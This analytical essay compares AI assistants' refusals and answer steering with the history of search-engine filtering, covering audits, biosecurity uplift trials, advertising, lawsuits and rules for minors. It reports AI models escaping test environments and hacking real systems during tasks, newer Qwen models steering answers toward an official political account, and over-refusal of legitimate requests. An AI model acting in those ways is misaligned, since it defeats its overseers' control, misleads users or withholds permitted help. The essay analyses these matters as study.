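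Measuring a trend reliably would require the same prompts, the same way of counting refusals, and repeated tests of each model. AI Watchman comes closest, but even it needed an almost completely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. Each run on GPT-5 cost $150 to $210. Repeating every prompt often enough to measure random variation could multiply that cost a hundredfold, which helps explain why most audits give only a snapshot.

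### Fewer refusals, more steering

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can refuse less while controlling information more. The study tested nine models that accept both images and text, seven of them Chinese, on politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Xinjiang. An AI judge assessed separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the Chinese government's official account. One answer called a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue a "military parade".

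The tests included four successive versions of Qwen, from oldest to newest.

| Version | Refusals | Answers promoting the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusal counts alone make Qwen appear to have become more open, at least until the latest version. A keyword search of the kind used in many audits found 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that promoted the official account. Users also have trouble spotting such answers, because a fluent description of a parade, for example, gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

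Judging whether an answer promotes an official account is subjective, and three human experts agreed with one another only moderately. Compared with their majority view, the AI judge missed more than half of such answers but was usually right about the ones it flagged, so the true percentages may be higher. The newest version of Qwen was larger than the oldest and had a different design, so it may have recognised more of the people and events. Yang and colleagues found that models promote the official account mainly when they recognise the subject. The newest version's answers were also about four times as long, which left more room for political comment.

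This trend covers one Chinese company, and China's rules on political content make steering more likely there than in most countries, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Claude has replaced refusals with propaganda. It does show why a falling refusal rate is weak evidence of less curation. A refusal is a bit like delisting, because the user doesn't get the material, while steering within an answer is closer to demotion. Google's published grounds for removing ordinary pages barely changed while its judgements about ranking multiplied, so assistants could resemble search even if they refused less every year.

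### The direction by subject

The big American assistants probably refuse to discuss political and cultural controversies less often than they did in early 2024. OpenAI changed its policy in that direction, and the models that Yu and colleagues tested almost always discussed challenged books. The abortion refusals of September 2025 show that a model can still become stricter on one subject without an announcement. DeepSeek remained very restrictive about Chinese politics in 2025.

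Rules on sexual content increasingly depend on the user's age. OpenAI's 2025 categories allowed for erotica in some contexts, while Meta and Character.AI restricted what their chatbots would do with teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company clarified its principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" in August 2026. An audit that uses only adult accounts would miss the tighter rules for teenagers.

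It is harder to say whether assistants refuse more or less when requests involve self-harm. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful request and wrote that some categories "require refusal or safe completion". If OpenAI's models now give more safe completions, refusals could fall even as the rules become stricter.

There is too little evidence on elections to tell whether assistants are refusing more or less. Copilot's refusals before the 2024 European elections came from one product with an unusually blunt filter. The strict version of Gemini that Noels and colleagues tested also dates from 2024, and their questions were about politicians in general, not how to vote.

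Anthropic became much stricter about biology with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then loosened its rules in August. A count of refusals might not have shown either change, because a weaker model still answered the user.

In cybersecurity, what a model will do now depends partly on who is asking. In August, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders to find and fix security flaws in systems they have permission to test. An approved professional may get help with a request that an ordinary user can't, so a single refusal rate would be misleading for both.

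## Where does the comparison with search fail?

OpenAI's separate access levels for security professionals have no close equivalent in search. Google gives an approved security tester and a criminal much the same links about a software flaw, because it ranks pages and does little to check who is reading them. Some of the other differences between search and AI assistants give an AI company good reason to refuse things that a search engine would list, while others give it reason to refuse less.

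### Writing the answer instead of linking to it

A search company can say that somebody else wrote the offending page, but that defence may not cover generated text. An assistant both writes the answer and decides what to leave out, a role that Çetin and colleagues call "the creator and the censor".

An assistant writes its own answers, which is a reason to take more care with each sentence but not much of a reason to refuse more often. Google can only list a toxicology textbook or leave it out; it can't remove a single page. An assistant can give a safe completion, which answers the question but omits the dangerous details. A company whose assistant refuses the whole subject gives up the main advantage of writing the answer itself.

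### Deciding before the answer exists

A request to delist a page gives its web address, so somebody at Google can read the page before deciding. An AI company has to write rules about answers that don't exist yet, so it writes them for categories of question that might lead to harm. A category will usually cover more harmless cases than a decision about one page would, which is a reason to expect over-refusal when a company adds a new safeguard.

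The company can loosen the rule once it sees the mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has begun to track such changes with 542 biology prompts in three tiers, from harmless questions to subjects it thinks companies should restrict. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models barely changed between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. The comparison covers only a month, and 57% is still a poor score on questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

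A company should rely more on advance rules when it can't undo the harm. If an assistant wrongly calls someone a criminal, the company can correct the error after a complaint, much as Google does with a search suggestion. If an assistant helps someone build a biological weapon, a complaint may come too late to prevent the harm.

### What the user can see

Users notice refusals more easily than demotions and complain about them more, but outsiders can also audit refusals more easily. In the AI Forensics test before the 2024 European elections, Gemini refused about 98% of election prompts and ChatGPT almost none. When the researchers repeated the test three months later, Copilot's refusals had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft had shared little about its reasons, but anyone who kept the prompts could rerun them and detect the change. A similar change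 in how Google demotes election sites would be much harder to detect, because a page's rank can change for hundreds of reasons.

Because users can see refusals, companies are under pressure to refuse less, which is mostly good. But companies also have a reason to choose methods that users can't see, like the weakened help that Anthropic built into Fable 5. A narrow, open refusal seems better than a broad one or a secretly worse answer, because a user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere.

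### One answer for one person

A page of search results gives readers some protection against a bad link, because another link may contradict it. An assistant usually gives one answer, so it needs higher standards on medical and other factual questions. On disputed political questions, setting out the main positions would be more useful than refusing to answer, and closer to what a page of search results does. Companies are tempted to refuse because a single verdict looks like their own opinion.

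An assistant can also fit its answer to the person asking. Search engines adjust for location and language, but a nurse and a suicidal teenager who type the same words about paracetamol will see roughly the same results. After twenty messages, an assistant may have fairly good evidence of which one is asking. This should let it refuse less often overall while being more cautious with the people who need it.

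People can lie to an assistant about who they are. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss the potentially risky biology in its middle tier, but an assistant can't verify a researcher through conversation alone. People can also split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions over a long conversation. They can do that with a search engine too, but the search engine won't combine the answers for them.

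### Acting on the user's behalf

A search engine can show someone how to cancel a contract, while an assistant working as an agent, which carries out tasks using other software, can send the cancellation itself. The danger then comes from what the assistant does, regardless of what the user learns from it.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. Because these incidents happened during tests, they don't show how often an ordinary user's assistant would do the same. But a rule about which subjects a model may discuss would have done little to prevent them.

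Assistants that can act for users should face stricter policies than search engines have, but the added strictness should apply to their actions rather than to the information they give. An assistant can safely explain how a bank transfer works, but it should still need the user's confirmation before making one. Refusing also does more harm once a task is under way, because an assistant that stops halfway through moving someone's files may leave the user worse off than if it had never started. The history of search offers almost no guidance on this, since a search engine's mistakes only send people to the wrong page.

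### Models that anyone can download

People who disliked Google's filtering could use Bing, as Couts advised in 2012. But they never had many alternatives, and Google still has over 80% of the world market, according to figures that Çetin and colleagues cite. Users of AI have a wider choice, which includes open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't recall those copies or add new refusals to them.

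bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example. A biology researcher and a colleague asked several models about a way of removing human material from patient samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered and scored 75%. All four open-weight models answered too, and the best two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%. DeepSeek took about three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

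The test consisted of one prompt, and the expert who wrote it also graded the answers, so its results can't be used to rank the models. It does show that a refusal may achieve little when a good answer is available elsewhere for a few cents. That is a reason to loosen the rules on tasks that open-weight models already do well, but not on tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, where refusals probably have the most effect.

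Some developers now assess their models' risk by comparing them with other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which ten participants planned a hypothetical biological task with Beam, a new model, and ten others did so with Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the test couldn't establish that because it had no group working without a model. Twenty participants are also too few for a reliable comparison.

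If each release is compared only with the previous one, ten in a row might each add a little and pass the test, while together adding a great deal. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would catch this, but it would also lead a company to withhold things that anyone can get from a free model. Neither baseline is enough alone.

### "You can find it with a search"

People who meet a refusal often object that the same information is one search away. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

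1. A search engine already leads to the information.
2. Anyone who wants it for a harmful purpose will look there if an assistant refuses.
3. So the refusal prevents little or no harm.
4. The refusal does inconvenience people with good reasons for asking.
5. So the assistant should answer.

For many requests this is right. It's hard to believe, for instance, that the chatbots that wouldn't explain hotwiring in 2024 saved many cars.

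The first premise is true of single facts, but people often infer from "every fact in this answer is public" that "this answer is public". An accountant sells almost only public information. Clients still pay because the accountant knows which of several thousand rules apply to them, can explain those rules plainly, and can work out why the tax office rejected last year's return.

An assistant can provide the same kinds of help, the first of which is assembly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with models that turn scattered information into a coherent plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Software raises a related problem, because some developers of specialised biology programs publish a paper but hold back details, partly to prevent misuse.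 *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such a program from what is public. If they can, holding back the details protects much less than it used to.

Explanation and troubleshooting are even further from what a search engine does. People now routinely show an assistant a photograph of their failed attempt at a procedure and ask what might have gone wrong. A web page can't help in that way because it was written once, for an imagined reader.

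The second premise also has a weakness, which is that it assumes a determined person. Somebody who has been planning a crime for months probably will search, but somebody in a crisis at two in the morning may not, and even a short delay could matter. Self-harm is therefore one of the subjects where the argument is weakest, even if a search would easily turn up the same facts.

Marginal uplift is the quantity that the argument takes to be zero. Written as a difference between two probabilities, it is

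u = P(success | assistant and search) − P(success | search alone)

If a share q of the people who ask have a harmful purpose, H is the harm they would do by succeeding, and B is the benefit of an answer to everyone else, then refusing is worthwhile roughly when

q × u × H > (1 − q) × B

Availability doesn't settle every case, as two examples with invented numbers show. If one car-theft question in a hundred comes from a thief, and an answer raises the thief's chance of success by one in a hundred, the assistant causes one extra theft per 10,000 answers. That harm is small compared with the benefit to all the people who have lost their keys. But if one biology question in a million comes from a would-be mass murderer, an answer raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, and success would kill a million people, the assistant causes one expected death per thousand answers.

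The second calculation also shows how this way of reasoning can go wrong. If H is large enough, it would justify refusing almost any question about biology based on guesses about q and u, and Fable 5's first safeguards came close to doing that. Nobody has a good way to measure q, though researchers have at least tried to measure u.

### What the trials found

Early results supported the availability argument. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The review also describes an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both tests used models from around 2023.

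Three larger or more recent trials also gave the control group the internet. The first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that resembled parts of the work of producing a virus. The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks.

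In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked on the study at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with an ordinary search engine. Experts rated the plans, which nobody carried out, without knowing whether the writer had used the model or the search engine.

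| Trial | Internet only | With AI models | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% completed them | No significant difference; risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Roughly 5% accuracy | Roughly 17% accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Baseline for comparison | Materially better plans in one field of four, the radiological | Ratings are expert judgements of plans on paper |

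The laboratory result doesn't prove that AI is no help. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so it had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

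A later reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the result less reassuring. It examined participants' notebooks and conversations from one of the tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had asked for materials, only 29 settled on an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were due to mistakes by mid-2025 models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard. SecureBio staff worked on both analyses and on the study by Zhang and colleagues, so much of the more worrying evidence comes from one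 organisation and its partners.

Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that number is an odds ratio. The rise in accuracy itself was somewhat smaller, though still large. On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet. The models working alone often scored even higher, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. But the novices were only solving problems on a screen, which is far from doing anything dangerous with the answers.

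The Amazon study gives the availability argument its best support. Experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the plans made with the model, depending on the field, involved expert-quality instruction. Yet in three of the four fields, the plans weren't materially better than those of people with a search engine. To count as materially better, they had to show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the rating scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people improving an earlier plan. An answer can therefore be excellent and look alarming without adding much to what the person could have done anyway.

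That study found no material uplift in biology, while Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on their biology problems. The studies used different models and different tasks, writing a plan in the first and answering questions correctly in the second. The safest reading is that uplift varies a lot by task, so neither "refusing is pointless" nor "refusing prevents disasters" holds as a general claim.

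These trials don't show which questions a company should refuse, because they compare having an assistant for hours or weeks with not having one, while a refusal withholds a single answer. Most of the help may come from ordinary explanations that no sensible policy would forbid. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial didn't test refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards of 2025 withheld little.

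Uplift isn't bad in itself, either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term also covers beneficial gains in what people can do. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI learned to grow cells six days sooner, and a novice who does that is much more likely to be a student than a terrorist.

### Fear of what the model can do

AI companies now openly hold back capabilities because they might let a beginner do an expert's work. There is no well-known case of a search company holding back a better index for that reason. Search companies have long had rules about dangerous material, but those rules applied to pages that already existed.

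Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. He named the same dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In a passage of the November essay that Johnson quotes, Amodei discloses that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its "misuse classifiers", the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had found them "not yet at the standard" it thinks more capable models need.

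Johnson's article conflates this pause with another decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Only the pause in releases bears on refusals, because it depends on how well the filters work.

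This pressure comes largely from AI companies' own predictions, so it can arise without an injured person, an unhappy advertiser or a court. It also grows as the models improve, whereas search companies had no comparable reason to hide more pages as their engines got better at finding them. When Opus 5.5 flagged the researcher's work, the model was "more capable" and had "stronger safeguards as a result", according to the notice.

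The Amazon study shows most clearly how such a fear can turn into a restriction. After finding uplift in the radiological field, the company trained the model against that kind of request and updated its content filters. It then repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. Amazon did this before releasing the model widely, when nobody outside the company had complained of harm.

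Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fear is justified, because an attack that a refusal prevented leaves no trace. Companies also have something to gain from the fear, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Still, holding back a product costs money, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have done so for less. The fear seems sincere, and the trials suggest that it is reasonable for some tasks and exaggerated for others.

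### Search engines that write and assistants that search

The best reason to keep using the comparison is that search engines and AI assistants are becoming more alike. Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, and by July 2025 it had replaced the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button on its home page with an AI Mode button for some people in the United States.

Search engines also use language models in ranking, where users don't see them. According to Çetin and colleagues, Microsoft used them in Bing to describe web pages and assess their quality, which reduced low-authority content by 35% and clickbait by 31%. The same kind of program that writes an assistant's answers now determines some of what a search engine demotes.

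Assistants have become more like search engines by searching the web, and people ask them many of the same questions. Çetin and colleagues cite a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which the two most common uses were getting practical guidance and seeking information. About 15 million American adults said in 2024 that generative AI was their main tool for searching online. Çetin and colleagues do not say that it has replaced ordinary search, because the companies publish too little about how people use it.

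The comparison is strongest when an assistant finds pages and summarises them. The user could have done the same with a search engine, and in both cases the people likely to complain are the person named in the story or the publisher who loses a reader. The comparison weakens as the assistant does more of the work itself, and it barely applies to an agent with access to someone's bank account.

Even for a simple question, a company may apply one standard to its search engine and another to its assistant. Microsoft's election filter kept Copilot from writing answers about elections and sent users to Bing, where Microsoft still linked to other people's answers.

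## What does the history predict, and how has it done so far?

The history of search suggests at least six predictions about AI assistants. As of December 2026, we already know how several have begun to turn out, so their fit with the past couple of years is weak evidence for them. Future events will be a better test, and the table lists a result for each prediction that would count against it if it occurred by the end of 2027.

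| Prediction | Condition it needs | What would count against it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads bring topic exclusions before they change answers | Ads stay separate from the answer | ChatGPT refuses more on harmless subjects that advertisers avoid | Supported so far |
| Lawsuits tighten the category sued over | A realistic chance of losing in court | Rules tighten just as much where nobody has sued | Partly supported |
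| Answers come to differ by country | Controls that a company can set country by country | The same questions, in one language, get the same answers everywhere | Little evidence |
| Stricter defaults arrive for minors | A usable way to estimate age | Teenagers' accounts get the same answers as adults' | Well supported |
| Open refusals give way to less visible steering | Users can't easily detect the steering | Refusals fall while omissions and slant don't rise | Mixed |
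| Restrictions, once adopted, are seldom lifted | Few people notice excessive caution | Companies loosen about as many rules as they tighten | Wrong as stated |

### Advertising, from precedent to test

Search advertisers could avoid awkward queries without asking for different results. Applied to assistants, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside certain subjects.
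2. An AI company can satisfy them by showing no ads on those subjects, and loses only the revenue from those ads.
3. If it made its assistant refuse those subjects instead, some users would leave, and it would lose the revenue from all their other conversations too.
4. So the company will exclude subjects from advertising first, and will change the answers only if exclusion stops working.

Withholding ads from subjects advertisers avoid would stop working if people mostly talked about those subjects. It would also stop working if ads moved inside the answers, because there would be no separate ad to withhold.

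OpenAI's record fits the argument so far. It excluded health, mental health and politics on the day its test began, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It published its ad policies in March and had revised them seven times by late November. In September it reserved the right to reject ads that conflict with its own business interests or competitive position, so the exclusions now protect OpenAI as well as its advertisers. Outside checking came in October. Until then, as Rijo pointed out, advertisers had mainly OpenAI's own rules to assure them about where their ads appeared.

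This supports the prediction less than it appears to. The exclusions arrived on the same day as the ads, so they could hardly have come after ads changed the answers. And if ads never change the answers, the "before they change answers" part of the prediction can never be shown to be false.

A stricter version of the prediction is that, through the end of 2027, ChatGPT won't become more likely to refuse questions about subjects that OpenAI's usage rules allow but its ad rules exclude, such as betting odds, cocktail recipes and the history of a recent war. There is little safety reason to refuse these questions, so a rise in refusals would be suspicious.

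Claude makes a useful comparison because, as Qiu and Mei recorded, it has no ads. Researchers could put the same questions to both assistants now and again in December 2027, and calculate

D = (G₂ − G₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where G is ChatGPT's refusal rate, C is Claude's, and the numbers mark the two dates. If the whole industry became more cautious, both rates would rise and D would stay near zero. ChatGPT might also become more cautious about everything, for reasons unrelated to ads. To allow for that, researchers could calculate D for subjects that advertisers like, such as pet care, and subtract it. If a rise of two percentage points or more remained, and chance was an unlikely explanation, the prediction would have failed.

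Suppose both assistants start by refusing 2% of these questions. Researchers would need about 3,400 questions of each kind for each assistant on each date, or some 27,500 answers in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and cheap plans. The audit used 91 simulated accounts and more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers collected 3,602 ads and found that accounts representing poorer users saw more of them. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference in income cut the odds by more than half. If ads ever began to change answers, but only where ads appear, poorer people would be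 the most affected.

The prediction has perhaps a four in five chance of passing the 2027 test. Its chances over ten years look much worse, because nothing technical prevents a company from selling influence over answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently nudged them towards it. The paper's own finding is more encouraging, since a short request for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Researchers wrote the nudges in these experiments, so the results show that models would comply, not that any company has asked them to.

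### Lawsuits, countries and minors

A company learns from a lawsuit which conversations may cost it money, and it can then change how its assistant handles them. OpenAI and Character.AI strengthened their protections for teenagers after bereaved families sued. But Anthropic tightened its biology rules when nobody had sued over biology, and Meta retrained its chatbots after a news report. Companies can therefore tighten their rules without being sued, and there is little evidence that the lawsuits were decisive.

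Lawsuits against OpenAI now offer a cleaner test. By early September 2026 the company faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty of them were new and concerned ChatGPT's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If the prediction is right, OpenAI should become stricter in 2027 with users who seem to be planning violence, without a similar change on other topics, such as politics. It might do this by reporting more users to the police, which would count as tightening but wouldn't appear in a refusal rate.

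The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the pressure because many of them overlap. For prediction, the eight that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October are closer to one lawsuit than to eight, because the attorneys general used the same outside lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix noticed, their complaints share long identical passages.

Google's separate French, German and Chinese services predict that AI companies will also vary their restrictions by country. A company can do this with a filter or a system prompt, but it can't vary what a single model has learned in training. DeepSeek refused to repeat sensitive pages about China almost as often in English as in Chinese, which suggests that its restrictions apply wherever the model is used.

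So far, ChatGPT's advertising differs by country more clearly than its answers do. OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads outside the United States. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that in the EU, OpenAI's privacy policy makes consent the legal basis for ads that draw on a user's earlier chats. Users who don't consent can still get ads based on the current conversation, and none of these rules change ChatGPT's answers.

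OpenAI's extra duties under the Digital Services Act begin in January 2027 and should provide better evidence of whether AI companies will follow the pattern set by search engines. If the company makes ChatGPT more careful about elections only for people in the EU, it will be repeating what Google did in France and Germany. If it retrains the model for everyone, European rules will also affect answers outside the EU, and the prediction drawn from search will have been wrong.

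Of the predictions in the table, stricter defaults for minors have most clearly come true. SafeSearch set the precedent, and such defaults are politically easy to adopt because politicians of all parties favour protecting children and few adults will campaign for teenagers' right to unfiltered chatbots. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say, or who it predicts, are under 18. Several American states and Britain have added legal duties.

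Most of this evidence is announcements and laws, though, and an announced or legally required default may change the answers very little. A good audit would compare the answers given to accounts that age-prediction software classifies as teenagers' with those given to adult accounts. It should also check the software's errors, since an adult misclassified as a 15-year-old will also get the stricter assistant.

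### Steering and loosened rules

Users punish refusals but rarely notice omissions, so companies have a reason to refuse less and steer answers more. Successive versions of Qwen followed this pattern closely.

The American evidence is mixed. Anthropic built a hidden limit into Fable 5, as predicted, but made it visible after a day of complaints. Whether safe completions fit the prediction depends on whether the assistant mentions what it has left out. People learned of the hidden limit from Anthropic's own safety document, and a company that disclosed nothing might have escaped the complaints. The known cases therefore probably make steering look rarer and less successful than it is.

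The least accurate prediction so far is that companies seldom lift restrictions. The reasoning is that a company gets blamed for harm after it loosens a rule, but rarely for being too careful. The prediction was roughly right for search, partly because people seldom saw what they were missing. But companies have loosened several prominent restrictions on assistants, including Google's on Gemini's pictures of people, Microsoft's on election questions, OpenAI's on controversial subjects and Anthropic's on biology.

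Some of these changes came within months, whereas Google took two years to unblock "bisexual" in autocomplete. The condition in the table explains the difference, because users can see when an assistant refuses them and can complain.

This list is biased towards loosening, because companies like to announce that they have relaxed a rule, whereas OpenAI announced nothing when GPT-5 began refusing pages about abortion. Even so, there are too many examples for it to be true that companies seldom lift restrictions. The narrower claim that they rarely lift restrictions on sexual content involving children or on serious help with weapons would hold, but almost anyone would have predicted that without studying search.

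### Eric Goldman's rival forecast

The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI Is Doomed*, reached a much gloomier forecast by comparing AI with the early internet. He expected a "regulatory tsunami" that would overwhelm generative AI and might wipe it out. American regulators had mostly left the internet alone in the 1990s, and Goldman offered four explanations for why they would not do the same with AI:

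- Decades of stories about murderous machines had taught people to fear anything called AI. Few stories had featured anything like the internet.
- The internet arrived when people were optimistic about technology. Generative AI arrived when many were angry with large technology companies.
- Partisans now look for political bias in every new way of publishing, and they can always find an anecdote to support the accusation.
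- The early internet had no giants. AI has rich incumbents, which can afford to comply with regulation and may welcome it because it burdens smaller rivals.

Goldman also pointed to a legal difference. Congress gave websites Section 230 in 1996, and the next year the Supreme Court gave online speech the highest level of First Amendment protection. Without equivalent protections, he expected, AI would face ignorant, censorial and partisan rules that conflict from state to state. These rules would either make AI useless for research and writing or leave only a few large companies able to provide it. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, a sympathetic reply, accepts all four explanations and singles out the point about Section 230 as especially good.

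Goldman was largely right about timing. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT out of the country about four months after its launch, while Google had been running for more than 15 years when a European court created the right to be forgotten. No regulator treated Google as an emergency in its early years, but search was never quite as free as his contrast suggests, since American copyright takedowns date from 1998 and Google was filtering its French and German results by 2002.

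His evidence for the scale of regulation was weaker. American state legislators introduced more than 400 AI bills in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023. But most bills fail, and the state chatbot laws that have passed are fairly narrow. They deal with companions, therapy and self-harm, and don't stop an assistant from explaining tax law or writing a cover letter.

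Goldman's fears about partisanship have largely come true, as in President Trump's order on "woke AI" and the Missouri attorney general's letters about a ranking of presidents. But Goldman also called it "ivory-tower fantasy" to think that regulators would take any step to shield generative AI. In December 2025, 20 months after his lecture, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. That is a step to shield the industry, though a far smaller one than a new Section 230.

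The forecast of doom has failed so far. In October 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Goldman could reply that AI would have been even more useful with lighter rules, which may be true but is almost impossible to check. *Generative AI is Doomed* (Goldman 2025), the journal version of the lecture, summarizes the forecast more mildly, saying the law will "limit or even negate" the technology's benefits. Almost any costly regulation would "limit" them, so this version is almost certain to come true.

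His fallback prediction, an industry of a few large companies, is closer to the truth. But the cost of computing power would have concentrated the industry even without regulation. Developers also still give away open-weight models that do well on many tasks, which he would not have expected if compliance costs were driving out competitors.

Goldman gave no deadline for his predictions, but the end of 2028 is a reasonable one. His view will look much more plausible if, by then, a law has kept a major general-purpose assistant out of the EU or a large American state for a year, or has stopped one from answering questions about a subject as broad as medicine. The closest case so far is ChatGPT's absence from Italy, which lasted about four weeks.

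So far, Goldman's comparison has been better at predicting when governments would act, and the history of search has been better at predicting what companies would do next. They have changed how they handle particular subjects, often on their own initiative, and kept their services running.

### How much can one history support?

Most of the evidence about search concerns Google. One group of managers and lawyers at one dominant company made its decisions, so 20 Google decisions are much weaker evidence than decisions by 20 companies. Google's history is also long enough to support opposite conclusions. Someone who wanted to predict that restrictions get lifted could cite the return of SafeSearch's Off setting.

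The score in the table doesn't prove much either. Two of the six predictions have clear support, and a person who tossed a coin for each would do at least that well 89% of the time. This comparison is crude, because the predictions weren't all as uncertain as a coin toss.

The pressures also overlap. In August 2025 companies faced pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots from the press, a senator, California's legislators and the Raines' lawsuit. When companies then tightened their rules, any one of these might have been enough. In hindsight it is easy to pick the one that best suits the argument. The best protection against this is to compare companies under different pressures, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

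In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that people who reason from a precedent list the differences between the two cases as carefully as the similarities. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Before the decision, an adviser named Russell Alexander had asked what information would make his colleagues change their minds. Neustadt and May thought that everyone relying on a precedent should answer his question. The third column of the table is an attempt to answer it for search.

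The choice of comparison can also settle an argument in advance. Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI Is Like…*, and argued that such comparisons influence which problems policymakers notice and which laws they apply. James Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* (2014) describes the same dispute over search engines, which one side compared to a conduit, like a telephone line, and the other to a newspaper editor. Grimmelmann preferred to compare a search engine to an adviser with duties to the person searching. The judge in Zhang v. Baidu compared it to an editor, and Baidu won. If he had compared it to an adviser, he would have had more reason to ask whether Baidu was misleading its users.

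Social media and broadcasting are the most obvious alternatives to search, and they would have led to some different predictions.

| Question | Search | Social media | Broadcasting | Assistants so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do advertisers change? | Which queries carry ads | Which posts a platform tolerates | The programme itself | Which conversations carry ads |
| Do restrictions last? | Mostly | Until politics or owners change | Some do; the US dropped its fairness doctrine in 1987 | Often not |
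| What happens for minors? | Filters on by default | Restricted teenage accounts | Adult material late at night | Stricter defaults |

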